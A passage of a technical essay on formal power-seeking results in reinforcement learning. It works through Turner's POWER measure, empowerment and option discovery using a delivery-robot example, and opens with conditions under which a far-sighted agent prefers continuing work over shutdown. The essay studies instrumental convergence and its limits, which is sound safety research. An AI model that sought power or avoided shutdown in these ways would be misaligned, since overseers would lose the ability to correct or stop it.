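This result can still hold when skills are unreliable. If a single attempt to reach a bench succeeds with probability q, the expected number of visits becomes q·γ/(1−γ), and the swap works when γ is above 1/(1+q). This threshold is 0.625 for q = 0.6 and about 0.91 for q = 0.1. A patient planner accepts a low chance of reaching the bench because work gives reward at every step, while shutdown gives it only once. In the earlier calculation, being off also gave reward at every step, so patience could not make up for the lower chance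 of success.

Krakovna and Kramar prove their result rather than testing it on trained agents. Their stated assumptions include that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, and that there are finitely many states and actions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* counts their paper among the power-seeking theorems and argues that results with substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to general claims about power-seeking.

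The assumption about unfamiliar states keeps the permuted goals compatible with training, but it also means that a planner with fixed skills relies on a controller that has never practised in any of the states the robot can now reach. The robot may need no skill to switch off, but it does need skill to find a bench in a strange building. A larger change from training lets us permute the goals more freely but gives us less reason to assume that the controller can carry them out.

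## Measuring power when only options are available

The counts so far show how many reward functions favour each choice. Turner and colleagues also give every state a score, called POWER, for how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. For the delivery robot, a state's score depends on whether we consider every movement the robot can make or only what its options allow. As before, results without a named source are derivations.

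### POWER and its normalisation

Take a distribution over reward functions in which all rewards stay within fixed limits. Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s at discount rate γ as

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · (the average over R of V*(s) − R(s)),

where V*(s) is the optimal value of s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent gets just for starting in s, which it can't influence. The factor (1−γ)/γ then puts the result on the same scale as the rewards. The weights in a visit distribution add up to 1/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Without the starting visit they add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

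The robot's best plan from h is to go to the bench with the highest reward and stay there, so its POWER at h is the average of that reward. For independent uniform rewards, this is 4/5 at any discount rate. By the same reasoning, its POWER is 2/3 at l and 1/2 at each terminal state.

The POWER of s0 does depend on γ. As γ approaches 1, only the best of the six terminal rewards matters, and the POWER of s0 approaches 6/7. As γ approaches 0, only the next state's reward matters, and the POWER of s0 approaches 2/3, which is less than the POWER of h. The robot therefore has more POWER in the corridor than at the lab entrance if it is far-sighted, but less if it is very short-sighted.

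POWER also depends on the reward distribution. If the reward is always 1 at X1 and 0 elsewhere, l has POWER 1 and h has POWER 0. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states across whole orbits of distributions. The visit distributions from h contain a copy of those from l, so h has at least as much POWER as l for most reward distributions.

### POWER in gridworlds

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo used computer experiments to study the effect of the discount rate. They drew a reward between 0 and 1 for every cell of a grid, calculated the optimal policy, and averaged over many draws. On a three-by-three grid, POWER was highest in the centre, from which every other cell is at most two steps away.

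With γ = 0.01, POWER in a maze was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Junctions had about the same POWER wherever they were. With γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. The same shift from many local peaks to a few central ones appeared on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

The agent in these experiments moved one cell at a time. Suppose instead that a planner has an option for reaching every cell from every other, discounts per decision, and counts only the rewards of cells where its options stop. Every cell is then one decision away, so all 220 cells have the same POWER, 220/221, and the central cells no longer have an advantage. This is the maximum possible, since Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward in any state. If the planner instead discounts per step and keeps its primitive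 actions, adding the options doesn't change any cell's POWER.

### What missing options do

For a planner with a fixed option set, we can define option POWER by replacing V*(s) in the formula with the highest value that any plan over its options achieves. Option POWER cannot exceed POWER, because no plan over options achieves a higher value than the ground optimum. But it can be much lower than POWER in one state and equal to it in another. The table shows this for average reward and independent uniform rewards.

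| Option set | s0 | h | l |
|---|---|---|---|
| one for each of the six terminal states | 6/7 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| X1, X2 and A only | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| X1 and all four benches | 5/6 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| all six, but those for B, C and D start only at h | 3/4 | 4/5 | 2/3 |

With options only for X1, X2 and A, h drops from 4/5 to 1/2 while l stays at 2/3. Going left now leads to more option POWER, even though going right still leads to more POWER in the ground MDP. The orbit argument also reverses, as it did when we counted optimal choices.

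In the ground MDP under average reward, a state always has at least as much POWER as any state the agent can be sure of reaching from it. In the last row, s0 scores lower than h because no option stops at h, even though the robot can walk there from s0.

Missing options can also trap a planner in a place that the robot could physically leave. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot can step back from h to s0, but its only options are to go to X1, X2 or A, and only "go to A" can start at h. As γ approaches 1, the difference in ground POWER between the two states approaches zero, but option POWER stays at 3/4 for s0 and 1/2 for h.

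All this assumes that the environment doesn't react to the option set, but in a negotiation it might. If a seller would accept $5,000 or more for a car, and a buyer who would otherwise pay up to $10,000 provably can't pay more than $5,000, the buyer may get the car for that price. The buyer does better with fewer options because the seller changes the offer in response.

### Power relative to what an agent knows

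Turner and colleagues consider a similar restriction in an appendix. A person choosing a lottery ticket could, in principle, follow a policy that picks the winning one, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER that uses a function, pol, which returns the best policy the agent knows for each reward function and discount rate. A state's score is the average, over reward functions, of 1−γ times the value of the known policy from the next state.

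In their example, an agent starts at a fork with 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions. Half of them lead left, where half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. The other half lead right, to a state where one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. The agent's POWER at the fork grows in three stages, which we can put into numbers by assuming uniform rewards and average reward:

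- Before it knows anything about the environment, it acts at random and scores 1/2, the average reward.
- After some exploration, it knows how to reach every terminal state except the two that each depend on a single action. It can pick the best of three, and scores 3/4.
- Once it knows the whole environment, it can pick the best of five, and scores 5/6.

In the middle stage, left leads to two outcomes the agent knows how to reach and right leads to only one, so left scores 2/3 and right scores 1/2. For the planner with options for X1, X2 and A, l and h have these same scores, respectively. In the final stage, right scores 3/4 and left still scores 2/3, so the ranking reverses.

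We can treat a planner's option set as a case of pol by letting pol return the flat policy of the planner's best plan. This doesn't work for the last row of the table. There, the robot's action at h depends on which option it is already running, but Turner and colleagues' pol returns a policy that depends only on the state.

An agent can also gain this kind of power without moving, by improving the policies it knows. If the planner at h starts with only "go to A", adding options for B, C and D one at a time raises its score from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5, with each new option adding less than the one before.

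### When seeking power is a detour

As the student's choice between trade school and college showed, the action that leads to more power can be the wrong one for an agent's goal. Turner and colleagues give a similar example with uniformly distributed rewards. As γ approaches 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, but going north is optimal in a third of cases and going north-east in two thirds. The two rankings differ because POWER measures how much reward the agent can expect from a state rather than how often it is optimal to go there.

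A planner that always adopts "reach the state with the most POWER" as its subgoal would go north under every reward function. If it already knows its reward function, going north is a mistake in two thirds of cases. If it will learn its reward function only after it arrives, going north is the better choice, because its expected value is 3/4 instead of 2/3. Likewise, a delivery robot that must pick a side before it receives its order should wait at h if it has all six options, but at l if it has only the options for X1, X2 and A.

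POWER is also a poor final goal. Suppose the robot could wait in the corridor, received its POWER as a reward at every step, and maximized average reward. It would wait there forever, because going to a bench would reduce its POWER to 1/2, and so it would never use its access to the benches.

### Counting outcomes in bits

An older measure, empowerment, doesn't use reward functions. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines it as the most information that a sequence of K actions can carry about the state the agent ends up in. If actions are deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach with K actions. The robot therefore has 2 bits of empowerment at h, where it can reach any of four benches with one action. It has 1 bit at l and 0 bits at a terminal state.

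If we measure the same information between options and the states where they stop, the planner with options for X1, X2 and A has 0 bits at h but still 1 bit at l. The ranking of h and l therefore reverses under both empowerment and POWER in this case, but the two measures grow differently. Doubling the number of benches from four to eight adds one bit to the empowerment at h, while POWER there rises only from 4/5 to 8/9.

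Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for requiring an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether that number is even or odd. In another, two states have equal empowerment for every number of steps, although only one lets the agent choose an early reward and a later reward independently. They acknowledge that one could adjust empowerment to handle these cases.

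Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, measure empowerment over options. Two options that always end in the same state count as one. The menu with three docking speeds for each bay lists six subgoals, but it would therefore give the robot only 1 bit on the docking side.

One of their experiments shows how much measured empowerment can depend on whether one counts fixed action sequences or options that respond to the current state. An agent could stay in a narrow corridor or enter an open area with a checkerboard pattern. On half the cells only left and right were safe, and on the other half only up and down. A wrong move sent the agent to a trap, and a correct move sometimes left it where it was. An agent that fixed its actions in advance soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on, so empowerment over fixed sequences was very low in the open area and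 higher in the corridor. With options that responded to the current state, the agent learned to reach many places in the open area.

Gregor and colleagues also argue that an agent should aim for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, rather than those where it has the most control now. With options for X1, X2 and A, the robot has more control at l, but if it expects to learn the way to the other three benches, it should go to h.

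#### Does more empowerment mean better results?

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that empowerment over skills guarantees a minimum level of success on unknown tasks. Each state's reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in the basic case, a variance equal to the number of states. The agent then picks its best skill for those rewards. On average, that skill earns at least about half the empowerment, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This average is similar to option POWER but uses a different distribution of rewards.

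The guarantee can be loose. In the nine-state example, as γ approaches 1, the guaranteed average is 0.69 at h and 0.34 at l, while the true averages are 3.09 and 1.69. Ji and colleagues stress that the guarantee also doesn't rank states. In their comparison, a state with two reliable skills has more empowerment than a state with three less reliable ones, but the state with three skills gives better results.

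Suppose instead that the robot can go to a dock room, where it can reach either of two bays without fail, or to a lab with three benches, where it reaches the bench it chooses 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Its empowerment is 1 bit in the dock room and 0.66 bits in the lab. But with uniformly distributed rewards, its option POWER is 0.667 in the dock room and 0.675 in the lab. A robot that maximized empowerment would therefore go to the dock room, while one that maximized option POWER would go to the lab.

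Ji and colleagues prove that, in continuous spaces, empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit for smoothly varying rewards shrinks towards zero. For example, a delivery robot that can stop at any of 1,000 distinguishable points within a centimetre has about 10 bits of empowerment, but few customers would care which point it chose.

### How option discovery can favour powerful states

Many algorithms build options that lead to the bottlenecks mentioned earlier, such as a doorway between two rooms or a key that opens a new level of a game. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes several ways to find bottlenecks. Q-Cut finds the weakest set of connections between a start state and a goal. Another method uses betweenness, which measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states.

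Abel describes a version by Şimşek and Barto that selects a state if its betweenness is considerably higher than that of states within a chosen number of steps. In the nine-state example, h lies on the shortest paths from s0 to four benches and l on those to two bays, so their scores are 4 and 2. The corridor has the most POWER under average reward but scores 0, because no path passes through it on the way to another state. Betweenness is therefore only a rough guide to POWER, although it does rank h above l.

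Adding a discovered option for reaching h raises the score of s0 from 3/4 to 6/7, as the last row of the table shows. An option for reaching l would not change the score, because the robot can already start docking from s0. The score can rise even if the algorithm is not instructed to seek power.

Şimşek and Barto weight each path by the reward the agent expects to earn along it. If only trips to the charging bays earn reward, l becomes the bottleneck, as it did when the engineers collected runs to teach the robot to recharge.

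Some methods group closely connected states and build options for moving between groups. *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the options from one such method overlap substantially with those from betweenness. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, every option the method found passed through a state that betweenness also identified, but in other environments, many of its options didn't lead to bottlenecks.

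Other algorithms search for options that maximise empowerment. The method of Gregor and colleagues rewards an option when a second network correctly predicts from the final state which option the agent was following. This pushes different options towards different places. On a noisy grid, 30 options ended in distinct, localised areas after training.

Bottlenecks can also have high empowerment. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment measures how many fewer attempts an agent needs to reach a future state if the agent commits to the right skill. At h, a robot that picks benches at random needs four attempts on average to reach D, while one that commits to "go to D" needs one, and the logarithm of that ratio is 2 bits. In a grid divided by a wall with a door, they found high empowerment at the door and in the middle of each half when γ was 0.5. When γ was 0.95, high empowerment was concentrated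 around the door.

But maximising empowerment doesn't determine which options a robot gets when it can learn only a few. Suppose it can learn three. Any three different terminal states, such as X1, X2 and A, give the same maximum score at s0, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits. Of the 20 possible sets, four contain only benches, 12 contain two benches and one bay, and four contain one bench and both bays. If training is equally likely to produce each set, a bench is best in two thirds of cases on average, as in the ground MDP. For a particular robot, however, a bench could be best in one third, two thirds or all of the cases.

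### Choices that power does not rank

Once we choose a distribution of rewards, POWER gives every state a number, so it can rank any two states. Christian Tarsney asks in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* whether any ranking can predict an agent's choices without such detailed knowledge of its goals. He considers an agent that chooses between branches of a decision tree and cares only about the final outcome. Its goals are random, and any goal is as likely as the one we get by swapping the values of two outcomes. Options fit this framework because a branch can represent the choice of an option.

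Some comparisons work well, such as those where one branch offers everything another does and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger branch. Suppose the planner with options for X1, X2 and A can add "go to D" without losing anything. D is the best of the four outcomes in a quarter of cases, and in the others the planner is indifferent to adding it. If it breaks ties with a coin toss, it accepts the new option with probability 5/8. So acquiring options is a convergent goal in Tarsney's sense, though a weak one in this example.

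He then proves that no complete ranking of branches can predict the more likely choice for every such distribution of goals. We can apply his proof to the six terminal states. One branch lets the planner rule out one state, after which the robot goes to one of the other five at random. Another branch lets the planner favour one state, which the robot reaches with probability 3/8, while each of the others has probability 1/8.

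An agent that is easy to please, with five states worth 1 and one worth 0, gets 1 by ruling out the bad state but only 7/8 by favouring a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with one state worth 1 and five worth 0, gets 1/5 by ruling out a bad state and 3/8 by favouring the good one. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is higher for favouring (0.589) than for ruling out (0.571), but we can infer little from this about an agent that is easy to please.

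The same problem can arise when the outcomes of two options partly overlap. Suppose "take the next free bench" ends at A or B with equal probability, while "dock if possible" ends at X1 with probability three quarters and at A otherwise. Both options reach A with probability at least one quarter, and this shared quarter can't affect the choice. Removing it leaves the bench option with one quarter at A and one half at B, and docking with three quarters at X1. In the orbit with a single reward of 1, the bench option is better in two cases and docking in one. In the orbit with a single reward of 0, docking is better in two cases and the bench option in one.

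Overlap doesn't always prevent a ranking. If the bench option stays the same and docking ends at X1 or A with equal probability, the shared 50% chance of A cancels out. That leaves B against X1, and each is preferred equally often in every orbit. If every option reaches one outcome for certain, a menu with more outcomes always ranks at least as high as a menu with fewer, even if some outcomes appear on both.

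Tarsney thinks power is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser can't be in a better position than that, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. At s0 with six reliable options, the planner has absolute power over the six terminal states. It loses this if any option is missing or sometimes fails. Tarsney expects power to be much less useful for predicting what agents do in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they may want.
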